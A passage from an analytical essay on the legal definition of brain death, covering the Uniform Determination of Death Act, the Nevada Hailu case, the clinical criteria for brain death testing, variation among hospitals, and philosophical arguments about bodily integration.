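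The Commission conceded that "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" might seem "doubly redundant". The repetition was meant to protect patients with injuries only to the brainstem, as well as patients like Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state who had breathed without a respirator for five years. The drafters chose "functions" over "activity" because brain cells can stay electrically or chemically active for a while after the brain has stopped doing anything for the body. But the Act does not list the functions or say how to distinguish them from activity. Wyoming had tried to make that distinction in 1979 by defining brain functions as "purposeful activity" as opposed to "random activity", but this definition leaves doctors to decide what counts as purposeful.

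Most earlier model statutes used the phrase "shall be considered dead". The UDDA uses "is dead", because the Commission did not want to suggest that the person might still be alive by some better standard. This is strong wording for a statute whose sponsors had not agreed on what death is. The Commission favoured the view that death is the end of the organism as a whole, but wrote that it had not needed to resolve all the differences between the leading concepts.

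The phrase "accepted medical standards" let doctors choose the tests. The Uniform Law Commission's 1978 text had used "reasonable" instead of "accepted", and the President's Commission worried that a jury might find a common medical practice unreasonable and hold a doctor liable for following it. "Accepted" ruled out one doctor's private method but allowed a procedure that "a substantial and reputable body" of doctors considered safe and effective, even if others disagreed.

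That still does not specify where the standard has to be accepted. Idaho, one of the first two states to pass the Act, defined accepted standards as "the usual and customary procedures of the community". Under that definition, the standard could vary from town to town, although the Act was meant to make the law the same everywhere.

### Whether the drafters should have been clearer

Clinton argues that the drafters deliberately gave up conceptual clarity to get an Act that everyone could support. States adopted it quickly, but in her view the compromise only hid the disagreements of the 1970s. She thinks they resurfaced when the Uniform Law Commission tried to revise the Act in 2020 and put the effort on hold in 2023. She also thinks a successful revision will need a firmer commitment to philosophical principles.

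Clinton's example of a clearer law is the one that Bernat and colleagues proposed in 1982, which kept only the brain criterion. If a patient was not on artificial support, doctors could use a prolonged absence of spontaneous breathing and circulation as a test for the loss of brain function. If machines were supporting the patient, doctors had to test the brain.

The President's Commission had considered a similar Canadian proposal and called it "conceptually acceptable", but thought it broke with tradition unnecessarily. Bernat and colleagues were surprised, because almost half of the state statutes passed since 1970 mentioned only the brain. They were right that the idea was not new to legislators, but several of those states later had to add wording about the heart and lungs, which suggests that the Commission was right about what legislators wanted in the text.

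There is also a good argument for leaving the theory out. People who think death is the end of the organism as a whole disagree about Karen Quinlan with people who think it is the end of the person, but both can agree that a patient who has lost every brain function is dead. Someone who believes death comes when the soul leaves the body can also accept the Act for legal purposes. The Commission acknowledged that it could not fully satisfy people who believe life continues as long as blood and air are moving, including some Orthodox Jews and Native Americans. It also rejected a clause that would have let people choose their own definition based on their beliefs.

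An agreement like this works as long as people's different reasons for signing lead to the same answer. It helps little when a patient meets all the usual tests for brain death but some small function remains, because the signers will then want different answers. Clinton is right about this weakness, but the clearer statute from Bernat and colleagues would not have removed it. It kept the phrases "all functions of the entire brain" and "accepted medical standards", which later caused trouble in Nevada.

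Spelling out a theory in the statute would have made it harder to defend later. According to *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a reply to Clinton, the original Act relied on evidence that the body soon dies once the brain stops integrating it, and this turned out to be wrong in some cases. The drafters' real mistake may have been to use a phrase as strict as "all functions" when they agreed only loosely on the reasons and had no list of functions to support it.

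### The case of Aden Hailu

On 1 April 2015, Aden Hailu, a 20-year-old university student, went to St. Mary's hospital in Reno with abdominal pain. Surgeons operated to look for the cause and removed her appendix. Her blood pressure was low during the operation, her brain did not get enough oxygen, and she never woke up. Three EEGs in the next two weeks showed brain activity. On 13 April the hospital's head of neurology, Aaron Heide, found that she was chewing on the ventilator tube and moving her arms when stimulated, and concluded that she was not brain dead. These signs were gone the next day. In late May doctors took her off the ventilator for ten minutes, and she did not try to breathe.

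The hospital told her father, Fanuel Gebreyes, that it would stop the ventilator, and he went to court. The doctors had followed the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology, the professional body for US neurologists. The guidelines require coma, no brainstem reflexes and an inability to breathe unaided. They call for an EEG or similar test only if doctors cannot fully test for these. Heide testified that the guidelines were the accepted standard in Nevada. One of the father's witnesses was Paul Byrne, who had argued in 1979 that brain death should require destruction of the brain. Another, the internist Brian Callister, called her chances "a long shot" but not zero, and conceded that she met the guidelines on a strict reading. The trial judge ruled for the hospital.

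In *Guardianship of the Person and Estate of Aden Hailu* (2015), the Supreme Court of Nevada reversed that ruling because the hospital had not established whether states with the UDDA accepted the Academy's guidelines, or whether those guidelines measured "all functions" of the entire brain. The court did not find that Hailu was alive.

On the first question, the hospital had offered little more than Heide's "yes" and a New Jersey report that actually said the guidelines were not uniformly accepted. The court read "accepted" together with the Act's clause on uniformity, so it looked for acceptance across the country. It found a long list of older cases approving the Harvard criteria, which included an EEG. It was also troubled that the hospital had done three EEGs in April and none after declaring brain death. The hospital's lawyer could not tell the judges why it had done any EEGs if they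 were unnecessary.

The court seems to have asked for too much. The President's Commission had written that a procedure needed only the support of a substantial and reputable body of doctors, not universal adoption. The New Jersey report itself described the guidelines as ones "upon which most hospitals and physicians rely", which should probably have been enough. Although the court said that it did not want to fix any criteria permanently, it gave a good deal of weight to what doctors had accepted around 1980.

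On the second, harder question, the court held that doctors choose the tests but the law sets the standard the tests have to meet. It cited research suggesting that the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, keeps working in some patients whom doctors have declared brain dead. A widely accepted test can fail to measure what the statute requires, and the drafters had not said what should happen in that case.

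The case went back to the trial court, which ordered a new EEG. Hailu died on 4 January 2016, before the judge ruled, according to KUNR, a public radio station in Reno.

The Nevada Legislature then addressed the first question in *Assembly Bill No. 424* (2017), which requires doctors to determine brain death under the Academy's 2010 guideline for adults or a 2012 guideline for infants and children, "or any subsequent revisions" that the relevant medical society approves. Valley Health System (2017), a hospital operator in Las Vegas, said that it had led the effort and that Nevada was the first state to formally adopt the Academy's standards.

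Nevada's new law specified which tests doctors should use, but it kept the phrase "all functions" and did not establish whether those tests measure every function. Nevada also deleted the clause on uniformity, giving up the sponsors' goal for the Act to make its own law more certain.

### Three ways to tie a law to a technical standard

A legislature can write the required tests into the statute. In 1981 the President's Commission counted at least ten countries that required specific tests by statute or regulation, usually an EEG or a scan of the brain's blood vessels. A family can then look up the required tests and ask whether the doctors did them. If Nevada had required a flat EEG, Hailu's father and the hospital would have had much less to argue about. But doctors had already revised the Harvard criteria several times by 1981, and the Commission feared that fixing one version in law would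 discourage better tests.

Nevada nearly did something similar. The first version of its bill, introduced in the legislature in March 2017, named only the Academy's guideline of 8 June 2010. It did not mention revisions or include a guideline for children. If that version had become law, doctors in Nevada would have had to keep using the 2010 guideline after the Academy issued a new one in 2023, until the legislature passed another bill.

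The final version avoids this by naming the document and its revisions. Doctors know which guideline to use, and the law stays current with medicine. But a private society can change what Nevada law requires, and the legislators who voted in 2017 could not know what the Academy would write in 2023. Voters, who can remove legislators, have no say in who runs the Academy. *Does the Uniform Determination of Death Act Need to Be Revised?* (Nguyen, 2020) examines a similar proposal by Lewis and colleagues, which would have put named guidelines into the UDDA itself.

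The original UDDA refers to accepted practice instead. This also keeps up with medicine, and it does not give one organisation control over the test. But nobody can look up exactly what the Act requires. In Kaplow's terms it is a standard rather than a rule, because a court may have to decide what it required after the doctors have acted. The Act caused little trouble of this kind for decades, perhaps because few families asked what "accepted" meant. Hailu's father did ask, and the answer depended on how well the hospital's lawyers had prepared.

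Naming the document and its revisions looks like the best of the three options for a test that hospitals use often and specialists revise every ten years or so. But the legislature should also specify what happens if the document and the legal criterion conflict. Nevada's statute requires the loss of all brain functions and also requires doctors to follow the Academy's latest guideline, but it does not specify which requirement takes priority if a guideline allows them to declare death while one function remains.

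## How brain death is tested and how much the tests differ

Nevada's doctors must now follow a guideline published in October 2023. The American Academy of Neurology wrote it with three other medical societies to replace separate guidelines for adults and children. Guideline Central's *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* (2023) lists its recommendations. Doctors first rule out anything besides the injury that could make the patient look brain dead. They then look for any sign of consciousness or reflexes, and finally check whether the patient tries to breathe.

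### Before the examination

Suppose an adult has been in a coma since their heart stopped for twenty minutes. Before doctors can evaluate the patient for brain death, they must know what injured the brain, and the injury must be a kind that can lead to brain death. A brain scan should fit that explanation. If the doctors don't know the cause of the coma, they must keep looking for it before they begin the evaluation.

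After a loss of oxygen like this one, the doctors should wait at least 24 hours in case some brain function returns. For children under two, the wait is 48 hours. For other injuries in older patients, such as a haemorrhage, the guideline requires only a "sufficient" wait, which the doctors have to judge from the kind of injury. In Kaplow's terms, the waiting period is a rule for some patients and a standard for others.

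The doctors then exclude conditions that can mimic brain death. The patient's core temperature must be at least 36 °C, and if it has been 35.5 °C or lower, they should wait 24 hours after warming the patient. An adult's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) should be at least 100 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg), because a brain that is short of blood may stop responding without being dead.

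Drugs are harder to exclude. If the laboratory cannot measure a sedative, the doctors wait at least five half-lives. A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of the drug, so after five about 3 per cent is left. They wait longer if the patient's liver or kidneys are working poorly. To check for drugs that paralyse the muscles, they can stimulate a nerve in the arm four times and count the thumb's twitches. Blood alcohol must not exceed 80 milligrams per decilitre. *Evidence-based guideline update* (Wijdicks, Varelas and colleagues, 2010), the Academy's previous guideline for adults, took this figure from the legal limit for driving.

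Some of the other limits have no firmer basis. The American Academy of Neurology's *2023 Brain Death Guideline*, a set of tables for doctors, gives cut-offs for blood chemistry, such as a sodium level below 130 or above 160 millimoles per litre. A note under the table calls them "practical thresholds based on consensus only".

### The examination and the apnea test

The examination needs little equipment. A doctor checks that the patient does not respond to sights, sounds or touch, then presses hard on the face, trunk and limbs to see whether pain causes movement. The doctor shines a bright light into the pupils, touches the surface of the eyes, turns the head and runs ice water into each ear while watching for eye movement. Touching the back of the throat should not make the patient gag, and a suction tube in the windpipe should not cause a cough. If the brain produces any response, the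 patient is not brain dead and the evaluation stops.

The spinal cord can produce reflex movements without the brain, however. *Determining brain death in adults* (Wijdicks, 1995), the background paper to the Academy's first guideline, describes brain-dead patients who grasped, raised all four limbs off the bed or moved their arms up to the breathing tube. The 2023 guideline recommends offering families the chance to watch the examination, and doctors should warn them about such movements beforehand. The warning seems wise, since few relatives would believe a doctor who called a movement a reflex only after it had happened.

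The last step is the apnea test. Carbon dioxide normally drives breathing: as it builds up in the blood, cells in the brainstem respond by triggering a breath. The doctors give the patient pure oxygen for at least ten minutes and adjust the ventilator until the carbon dioxide pressure in the arteries is normal, between 35 and 45 mm Hg. They then stop the ventilator's breaths while keeping oxygen flowing into the lungs, and watch for any attempt to breathe. After eight to ten minutes they take a blood sample. The result supports brain death if

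1. the patient has not tried to breathe,
2. carbon dioxide has reached at least 60 mm Hg and is at least 20 above where it started, and
3. the blood has become more acidic, with a pH below 7.30.

A single breath during the apnea test means that the patient is not brain dead. Doctors also have to stop the test if the patient's blood pressure or oxygen level falls too far. In one series of 212 patients that Wijdicks, Varelas and colleagues cite, doctors could not attempt the test in 7 per cent and had to abandon it in another 3 per cent.

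When part of the evaluation is impossible or unclear, doctors can use an extra test to see whether blood still flows to the brain. The guideline accepts an X-ray of the brain's arteries after an injection of dye, a scan with a radioactive tracer or, in adults, ultrasound, but it rules out the EEG. Doctors must not use an extra test to skip a part of the examination they could have done, or to get around a high level of sedatives.

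An adult needs only one examination and one apnea test. A child needs two of each, with different doctors doing the examinations at least 12 hours apart. These steps don't test whether the brain still controls hormones, and the guideline allows doctors to declare death even if it does. The official time of death is when the laboratory reports that the carbon dioxide and acidity targets have been met, so it depends partly on how quickly the laboratory works.

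### How the numbers have changed

The main requirements for adults have moved in different directions since 1968.

| | 1968 (Harvard) | 1995 | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest temperature | 32.2 °C | 32 °C, but 36.5 °C for the apnea test | 36 °C | 36 °C |
| Lowest systolic blood pressure | none given | 90 mm Hg for the apnea test | 100 mm Hg | 100 mm Hg |
| Examinations | two, 24 hours apart | second advised after 6 hours | one | one |
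| End of apnea test | 3 minutes off the ventilator | carbon dioxide of 60 mm Hg, or a rise of 20 | 60 mm Hg, or a rise of 20 | 60 mm Hg and a rise of 20, with pH below 7.30 |
| EEG | "when available" | optional | optional, if other tests fall short | not accepted |

The most recent change to the apnea test affects many patients. Under the 2010 guideline, a patient who started with a carbon dioxide pressure of 35 mm Hg could meet the threshold at 55, because that was a rise of 20. The same patient now has to reach 60. A patient who started at 45 used to need 60 and now needs 65.

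The figure of 60 came from a small number of patients who met the other criteria for brain death but made some effort to breathe when their carbon dioxide rose. Wijdicks reported in 1995 that four patients breathed effectively at 30 to 37 mm Hg, while others made weak, ineffective breathing movements at 41 to 51. A target of 60 leaves some margin above all of these levels. But Wijdicks also wrote that nobody knew what level would most strongly stimulate a badly damaged brainstem, so it is unclear how large the margin is.

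The minimum body temperature for testing has a similar history. Brainstem reflexes weaken below about 32 °C and can disappear below 27 °C, but Wijdicks noted that an injured brain might be vulnerable at higher temperatures. Raising the minimum to 36 °C adds little work, since staff can warm most patients with a blanket.

Meanwhile, the second examination for adults disappeared. In 1995 Wijdicks called the six-hour interval "arbitrary", and by 2010 the Academy's reviewers had found too little evidence to set any minimum period of observation. The University of Arizona's *Clinical Practice Determination of Brain Death* (2024), which cites the 2010 guideline, gives the main argument for stopping at one examination, which is that in no published case did a second examination show recovery after a doctor had done the first one properly. This argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the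 first examination being done properly, and a second examination by another doctor might catch one that wasn't.

The Academy's experts acknowledged their reliance on judgement. Wijdicks, Varelas and colleagues called their step-by-step protocol "opinion-based" and wrote that other protocols might be equally informative. An appendix to the 2023 guideline (American Academy of Neurology, 2023) shows the questions panel members voted on over six rounds. In the later rounds they considered, among other things, whether each step would make an accurate determination more likely at acceptable risk, and whether an intensive care unit could feasibly do it.

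### How often the tests are wrong

The largest early study of the criteria, summarized in *An appraisal of the criteria of cerebral death* (1977), covered 503 patients who were in a coma and not breathing. In a subgroup of 187, only two patients survived, and both had taken drugs.

Without those two, there were no survivors among 185 patients. That is reassuring, but it does not show that the error rate is zero. If p is the true chance that a patient like these survives, the chance of seeing no survivors among 185 is (1 − p)¹⁸⁵. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.016, so at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be as high as 1.6 per cent, or 16 mistakes in every thousand declarations. (Dividing 3 by the number of patients gives nearly the same answer.) The study gives no reason to think the rate is that high, but it was too small to rule it out.

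Leaving out the two survivors is fair when judging the criteria, because the Harvard committee had already excluded patients with sedatives in their blood. It is less fair when judging hospitals, which sometimes fail to detect a drug. With both included, the upper limit is about 3.3 per cent.

To bring the limit down to one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 patients and no survivors. They would also have to keep every patient on full support, which is rare because doctors usually stop the ventilator after declaring death or surgeons remove the organs. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* (Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty, 2025) reports that some ethicists therefore call the lack of recoveries a self-fulfilling prophecy. This objection is a serious problem for anyone who treats the lack of recoveries as proof, but it does not show that patients would have recovered,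 and the autopsies from the 1960s suggest that most could not have.

Published case reports are the other main source of evidence. The 2010 reviewers searched thirteen years of medical literature and found no adult who had recovered brain function after doctors declared brain death under the Academy's criteria. They found nine reports of conditions that resembled brain death, including a severe nerve disease, insecticide poisoning and an overdose of a muscle relaxant, but doctors had not completed the full examination in any of these cases. *Neonatal and Pediatric Organ Donation* mentions several children who seemed to meet the clinical criteria and later regained normal function. All of them had nearly drowned in cold water, and current guidelines exclude patients who are still cold.

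The claim that there are no false positives has since become less certain. According to Fitzsimmons and colleagues, the Academy conceded two in 2023. *Curriculum Innovation*, a paper about training doctors and nurses, nevertheless states that no diagnosis is known to have been wrong when doctors followed the guidelines. Barnes and Greer (2020), in *Inconsistency in Brain Death Determination Should Not Be Tolerated*, wrote more carefully that there had been no "legitimate, unconfounded" false positives.

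These qualifications are necessary, because a failure to do a required test is not a flaw in the guideline. But they also make the claim hard to disprove. If a patient recovers, someone can usually find a drug, a low temperature or a missing step in the records, and the case no longer counts against the criteria. A family also has to worry about mistakes in applying the criteria, which the claim does not cover.

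Some alarming stories involve a mistaken prognosis, not a mistaken diagnosis of brain death. *Brain Dead or Alive* (Bazer, Orwitz and colleagues, 2024) describes a 32-year-old man whose heart stopped while he was jogging. His doctors expected a very poor outcome, and after fifteen days his family agreed to remove the breathing tube and donate his organs. He kept breathing, and he was later able to walk and talk. The prognosis was a terrible misjudgement, but nobody had declared him brain dead. His brainstem reflexes had been intact throughout, so the brain death examination would have correctly found that he was not.

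### What hospitals' policies require

Hospitals apply a national guideline through their own written policies, which researchers have compared several times. For an early survey, published in 2004, researchers asked 600 randomly chosen US hospitals for their policies and obtained 106. The policies differed most in which conditions doctors had to rule out before the examination and in how to do the examination. Hospital size made little difference, so a lack of resources alone did not explain the variation.

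Brain death policies varied even among the best-known hospitals. Barnes and Greer summarise a 2008 study of the fifty institutions that a US magazine had ranked highest for neurology and neurosurgery. Only 63 per cent of the policies required a known cause of the brain injury, and only 55 per cent specified that sedatives and paralysing drugs must be absent. Fewer than half required a specialist in the brain or nervous system to take part.

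Greer, Wang and colleagues carried out a much larger survey for *Variability of Brain Death Policies in the United States* (2015). Organ procurement organisations, the regional bodies that arrange donation from the dead, helped them obtain 492 usable policies from all fifty states.

| Policy requirement | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Apnea test | 97.4% |
| No effect from sedatives or paralysing drugs (one or both) | 94.3% |
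| Coma | 89.8% |
| Known cause | 82.9% |
| No low blood pressure | 56.2% |
| Expertise in neurology or neurosurgery | 33.1% |

One policy in ten did not mention coma, presumably because doctors at those hospitals thought it too obvious to write down. It is hard to believe that they were declaring conscious patients dead. Leaving out low blood pressure is more worrying, because a tired doctor could easily overlook it. Greer and colleagues found that 181 of 228 policies (79.4 per cent) required a temperature of at least 36 °C, but the 228 were probably only the policies that gave any temperature. If so, only about 37 per cent of all the hospitals had adopted the 2010 limit.

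Some of the variation came from hospitals that required more than the guideline did. The Academy thought one examination was enough for an adult, but 65.9 per cent of the policies required two and 20.9 per cent required more, some as many as five. A patient could therefore be legally dead after one examination at one hospital but need three at another.

The 2010 guideline probably helped. Barnes and Greer report that when researchers looked again at fifty top-ranked institutions in 2015, their policies followed the Academy's recommendations more closely overall, including on the apnea test, but many details of the examination still differed.

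No comparable national survey seems to have appeared since the 2023 guideline, which has given hospitals more to update. In the survey by Greer and colleagues, 78.8 per cent of policies listed the EEG as an extra test, but the Academy no longer accepts it. Reference works can also contain outdated advice. The Merck Manuals' table for doctors, *Guidelines for Determining Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria in Patients*, cites the 2023 guideline as its basis but still lists an EEG as a way to confirm the diagnosis.

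### What doctors do in practice

Even a hospital with a good policy may not examine every patient properly. *Variability in Diagnosing Brain Death at an Academic Medical Center* looked at 76 brain death cases at one hospital between 2011 and 2015 and found documented strict adherence in only 38.2 per cent. In some of the other cases, doctors may have done every test but not recorded them all, which would make the result hard for a family, a court or a colleague to check.

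Between June and September 2023, just before the new guideline came out, Sarhadi, Hendershot and colleagues surveyed organ procurement organisations, which see cases from many hospitals (*Verification of Death by Neurologic Criteria*, 2024). Only three of the twelve that completed the survey thought all their hospitals followed the 2010 guideline in practice. Nine were concerned about doctors' knowledge, and ten had received referrals for patients whose declaration of brain death was later reversed.

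A second doctor may have noticed a weak cough or a sedative that the first had missed, so a reversal does not mean that the patient recovered. Only twelve of the country's 57 organisations took part, and those with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer. Even so, ten out of twelve is a lot for an error that is not supposed to happen, and it suggests that mistakes in applying the criteria are a bigger danger than faults in the criteria themselves.

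### Differences between countries

Doctors disagreed about the tests almost from the beginning. In 1971 two doctors in Minnesota, Mohandas and Chou, published criteria that left out the EEG, because autopsies had led them to locate brain death in the brainstem. Britain's medical royal colleges took a similar view in 1976. On this view, the brainstem controls both breathing and consciousness, so losing it is enough for death. De Georgia points out that a patient with some electrical activity in the upper brain could therefore be dead in Britain but alive in the United States.

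In practice, that difference is now smaller than it sounds, because US doctors who follow the 2023 guideline do not use an EEG and so would not see the activity. The two approaches can still lead to different results when an injury begins in the brainstem or the cerebellum next to it. British doctors need to establish only that the brainstem has stopped working. The US guideline recommends that doctors also have a scan showing catastrophic damage to the upper brain before they begin testing.

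Countries in continental Europe differ more over the extra tests than over the clinical examination. *Brain death and postmortem organ donation*, a survey of 67 European centres that treat head injuries, found that all agreed on the clinical examination, but 64 per cent also required an extra test.

The World Brain Death Project, an international group of experts, tried to reduce such differences in 2020. According to *Consent to testing for brain death*, it produced more than a hundred recommendations and suggestions but acknowledged that robust data were lacking. Its work influenced Canada's 2023 guideline. *New developments in guidelines for brain death/death by neurological criteria* (Greer, Lewis and Kirschen, 2024) describes the 2023 US revision as part of this wider effort. But Fernando Goldenberg, a neurologist who helped write the project's consensus statement, told MDedge, a medical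 news site, that a single global guideline was unlikely. Policies vary widely, and some countries do not recognise brain death.

India uses the brainstem standard and has a more demanding procedure than the United States, where an adult may need only one doctor and one examination. India's first national guidelines, launched in August 2026, require a board of four doctors to certify the death after two sets of tests at least six hours apart. Publishing the guidelines was not enough to put them into practice. *Centre asks states to ensure hospitals follow national guidelines for brain death* (Bajeli-Datt, 2026) reports that by October the central government was asking the states to make sure that hospitals followed them.

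### Why guidelines did not produce uniformity

US doctors have had national guidance since 1981, but testing still varies, partly because of the law. Barnes and Greer think the open-ended phrase "accepted medical standards" gave hospitals legal room to differ. State rules also differ. Fitzsimmons and colleagues note that Florida, New Jersey and Virginia require a specialist in neurology or critical care to declare brain death, while New York does not require a neurologist. The University of Arizona's document leaves the number of examinations to state rules, so two hospitals could both follow it and still test differently.

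*Guidelines for the Determination of Death* (1981) described its criteria as "advisory", and in 2010 the Academy's experts said that other protocols might be as good as theirs. These caveats were honest, given the evidence, but a hospital administrator could reasonably conclude from them that there was no hurry to replace a policy that seemed to work.

Greer and colleagues suspect that the apparent absence of false positives had the same effect, because hospitals had never heard of a patient recovering after a proper declaration and so felt safe with their old policies. Revising a policy also takes time, and nobody outside the hospital held busy doctors and administrators responsible for doing it. Unless someone on the staff pushed for the change, it could wait for years. Even professional bodies can be slow. The Indiana State Medical Association (ISMA) reported only in April 2026, in *New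 definition of brain death adopted*, that it had replaced its outdated policies with the 2023 guideline.

Checklists have been the most common remedy. The Academy added one in 2010, and the 2023 guideline has a longer one and an interactive version. The Neurocritical Care Society, a body for brain injury specialists, offers hospitals a sample policy to adapt. A checklist makes it harder to forget to check blood pressure, but doctors still have to know how to do each step. It can also introduce errors. The checklist published with the 2023 guideline requires a low level of pentobarbital "if the patient received phenobarbital", a different drug.

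Bazer and colleagues cite research showing that roughly a quarter of doctors at academic hospitals had no formal training in the brain death examination. The 2023 guideline therefore recommends specific education and evidence of competence, such as a supervised evaluation. *Curriculum Innovation* reports that a standard course improved the competence of doctors and nurses. *Determination of Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria in Adults*, a short visual guide for teachers that Cormier, Marinelli and colleagues published in May 2026, still describes variation in practice as widely reported.

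Some hospitals have started to review their own brain death determinations. An abstract for the American Academy of Neurology's 2026 meeting describes a committee that reviewed 66 determinations made at one hospital between January 2023 and June 2025 and gave the doctors individual feedback. Such a review is more likely to find a missed step than another policy revision is. Barnes and Greer also hoped that national hospital accreditors would check hospitals' policies, which would give administrators a strong reason to update them.

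Organ donation provides the closest thing to a routine outside check. Federal rules require organ procurement organisations to verify that a potential donor has been declared dead according to law. Of the twelve organisations surveyed by Sarhadi and colleagues, ten reviewed every determination independently, and all had at some point asked a hospital for more testing. But the requirement covers only potential donors, so the families of patients who cannot donate have to rely on the hospital to find its own mistakes.

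## Why the legal definition and the medical tests diverged

Better training can prevent missed steps, but the tests would still not measure what the law requires. The UDDA requires that all functions of the entire brain have ceased. Some patients are found brain dead even when every test is done properly and a small part of the brain still works. The main argument for treating the loss of brain function as death also depended on a claim about the body that is false in some cases.

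### The argument from integration

A living body holds its temperature steady, clears its waste and adjusts its blood pressure, and its organs depend on one another. In arguing for the whole-brain standard in 1981, the President's Commission described death as the moment when these systems stop forming an integrated whole. Some cells or organs might live on for a while after the organism had died.

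1. An organism is alive only while its major systems work together as a whole.
2. The brain makes them work together, and no machine can take over that job.
3. An organism whose entire brain has stopped working for good is therefore dead, even if a ventilator keeps some organs going.

A defender quoted in *Death, unity, and the brain* wrote that without the brain, the body's parts "cease to be an integrated dynamic unity". On this view, heartbeat and breathing were always just signs of integration. The President's Commission compared them to a window. When a ventilator blocks it, doctors can see the same event through another window by testing the brain.

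The Commission also considered an objection that later became important. With intensive care, doctors could keep temperature, blood pressure and metabolism steady in some patients who had lost all brain function, so critics argued that these patients were dying, not dead. The Commission noted that doctors could typically do this for only several days, and replied that a ventilator replaces the chest muscles but not the many functions of the brainstem. It added that patients with a working brainstem can sigh, yawn and follow a light with their eyes, while patients without any brain function lie motionless.

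That contrast is real, but it shows only that one group is more badly injured than the other. The Commission admitted that it was "not easy to discern precisely" what made the less injured group alive. The argument therefore relied largely on the expectation that the body would soon collapse. If bodies always fail within days after the brain stops working, it is reasonable to think that the brain was keeping them working as a whole.

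### Bodies that did not fall apart

In *Determining the time of death* (1999), the neurologist Alan Shewmon describes how he came to reject his own earlier argument. In 1985 he had argued that brain death was death and that losing the cortex alone might be enough. He then met two children born without cerebral hemispheres who could tell familiar people from strangers and responded to music with appropriate emotion, although the textbooks said such children could never be aware of anything. Shewmon dropped his claim about the cortex in 1989, and in 1992 he stopped accepting brain death as death.

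In 1998 Shewmon published a collection of cases in which the body survived for at least a week after a diagnosis of brain death. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* gives his counts as 161 patients at one week, 67 at two weeks, 32 at four weeks, 15 at two months and 7 beyond six months. In his 1999 lecture he put the total at about 175. Most of these cases came from the medical literature, and a few from news reports, his own experience or other neurologists.

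Among the 56 cases with enough detail for statistical analysis, all nine patients who lasted more than four months were under 18, and none of the 17 patients over 30 reached two and a half months. Patients also lasted longer if their injury was confined to the brain than if it affected the whole body, as in a car crash. Shewmon concluded that early collapse had more to do with the state of the rest of the body than with the loss of brain function. This seems right, since survival varied so much among patients with the same diagnosis.

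The longest case was a boy Shewmon calls TK. He caught meningitis at four, and the pressure in his head split his skull bones. Afterwards he had no brainstem reflexes, could not breathe on his own and had a flat EEG. His mother refused to stop treatment and eventually took him home, where he lived on a ventilator and a feeding tube. He grew, healed from wounds and recovered from infections. A scan showed membranes and fluid where his brain had been. His heart stopped when he was 24, and the autopsy found no identifiable nerve tissue inside his skull.

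Other patients in the collection did things that are hard to describe as the work of separate organs. Twelve women carried pregnancies, three children grew proportionally, and two went through puberty. Seven patients lived outside a hospital.

Shewmon also compared brain death with a complete injury at the top of the spinal cord. The injury cuts off nearly all of the brain's control over the body, apart from one nerve and the hormones of the pituitary gland. The patient needs a ventilator, but nobody thinks the patient has died. If losing the brain's control turned a body into a collection of parts, it should do so here too. The patient may be awake and talking, which is an excellent reason to say the patient is alive, but that reason is separate from whether the body is integrated.

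### How defenders replied

Some critics doubted that all of Shewmon's patients had been brain dead, because many reports were old or incomplete and he had not done a formal apnea test even on TK. This doubt is fair for the collection as a whole, but it is hard to maintain for TK, whose autopsy found no brain.

Eelco Wijdicks and James Bernat, two leading defenders of brain death, called Shewmon's cases "anecdotes yearning for a denominator". Shewmon had searched for long survivors, so his collection could not show how common they were. Hospital records could not show this either, because so few patients stay on support after the diagnosis.

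The best available count of cases comes from *Taking the pulse of brain death* (2024), which pooled 47 articles covering 1,610 patients. With continued support, the body survived for eight days on average, and the longest case lasted 19.5 years. No patient who survived for a week or more recovered. The review also found nine misdiagnoses. Eight patients had some sign that did not fit the guidelines but still had no chance of survival, and the ninth, a newborn, recovered fully.

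An average of eight days is close to what the President's Commission said in 1981, so it described the typical patient accurately. But the integration argument has to hold for every patient. If the brain is what makes a body a whole, no body should be able to grow up without one, and TK's did. Such cases are rare, which matters a great deal to a family asking what will happen next, but their rarity doesn't make the argument sound.

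Bernat (2023), in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, still defends a version of it. He argues that technology can keep many parts alive after the organism as a whole has died, because the functions that emerge from the parts' natural interaction, and make them one organism, are gone. His opponents mostly accept this idea of death but deny that it applies to brain-dead patients. They seem to have the stronger argument. Healing, growth and pregnancy look like functions that emerge from many parts working together, and it is unclear what further evidence of wholeness there could be.

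### A new reason for the same line

The President's Council on Bioethics, another advisory body to the US president, reconsidered the problem in *Controversies in the Determination of Death* (2008). The Council accepted Shewmon's main physiological point, that integration comes from many organs acting together and does not depend on any one of them, but still concluded that brain death was a valid standard. Some members wanted a better justification than the one from 1981, and a few thought there was enough doubt to treat brain-dead patients differently.

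The new justification starts from the idea that living things have needs. A stone persists without doing anything, but an animal has to get oxygen and food from its surroundings. The President's Council on Bioethics called this the organism's "fundamental vital work" and said that it depends on three capacities:

1. openness to the world, such as noticing light or pain;
2. the ability to act on the world to get what the organism needs;
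3. an inner drive to act, which need not be conscious.

Breathing without a machine involves all three. As carbon dioxide builds up, the body detects a need and contracts the diaphragm to draw in air. A ventilator produces the same movement without drive from the patient. Consciousness is also enough to show that an organism is alive, so a person who is awake but paralysed and ventilated is living. A patient who has permanently lost both consciousness and the drive to breathe can no longer do the vital work and, on this account, is dead, however well the kidneys and immune system work together.

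This argument avoids the false claim about rapid collapse and explains why doctors look so carefully for a single breath. But it is not obvious why drawing in air should count as vital work when fighting bacteria from outside the body does not. Shewmon had already argued that "breathing" can mean two things: moving air in and out of the lungs, which either the brain or a machine can do, and using oxygen in cells throughout the body, which continues after brain death. The Council replied that he had left out the drive to breathe. He had, but a critic can still ask why the drive matters more than the cells' use of oxygen.

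The Council was also looking for a better reason to keep a line that hospitals had used for decades. This raises the suspicion of motivated line-drawing, which means placing or reading a line to reach a result wanted for other reasons. The suspicion doesn't refute the new account, because people can often sort cases correctly before they can explain how. A bigger problem for the law is that the account requires only the loss of consciousness and breathing, while the UDDA requires the loss of every function of the brain.

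### The part of the brain that often keeps working

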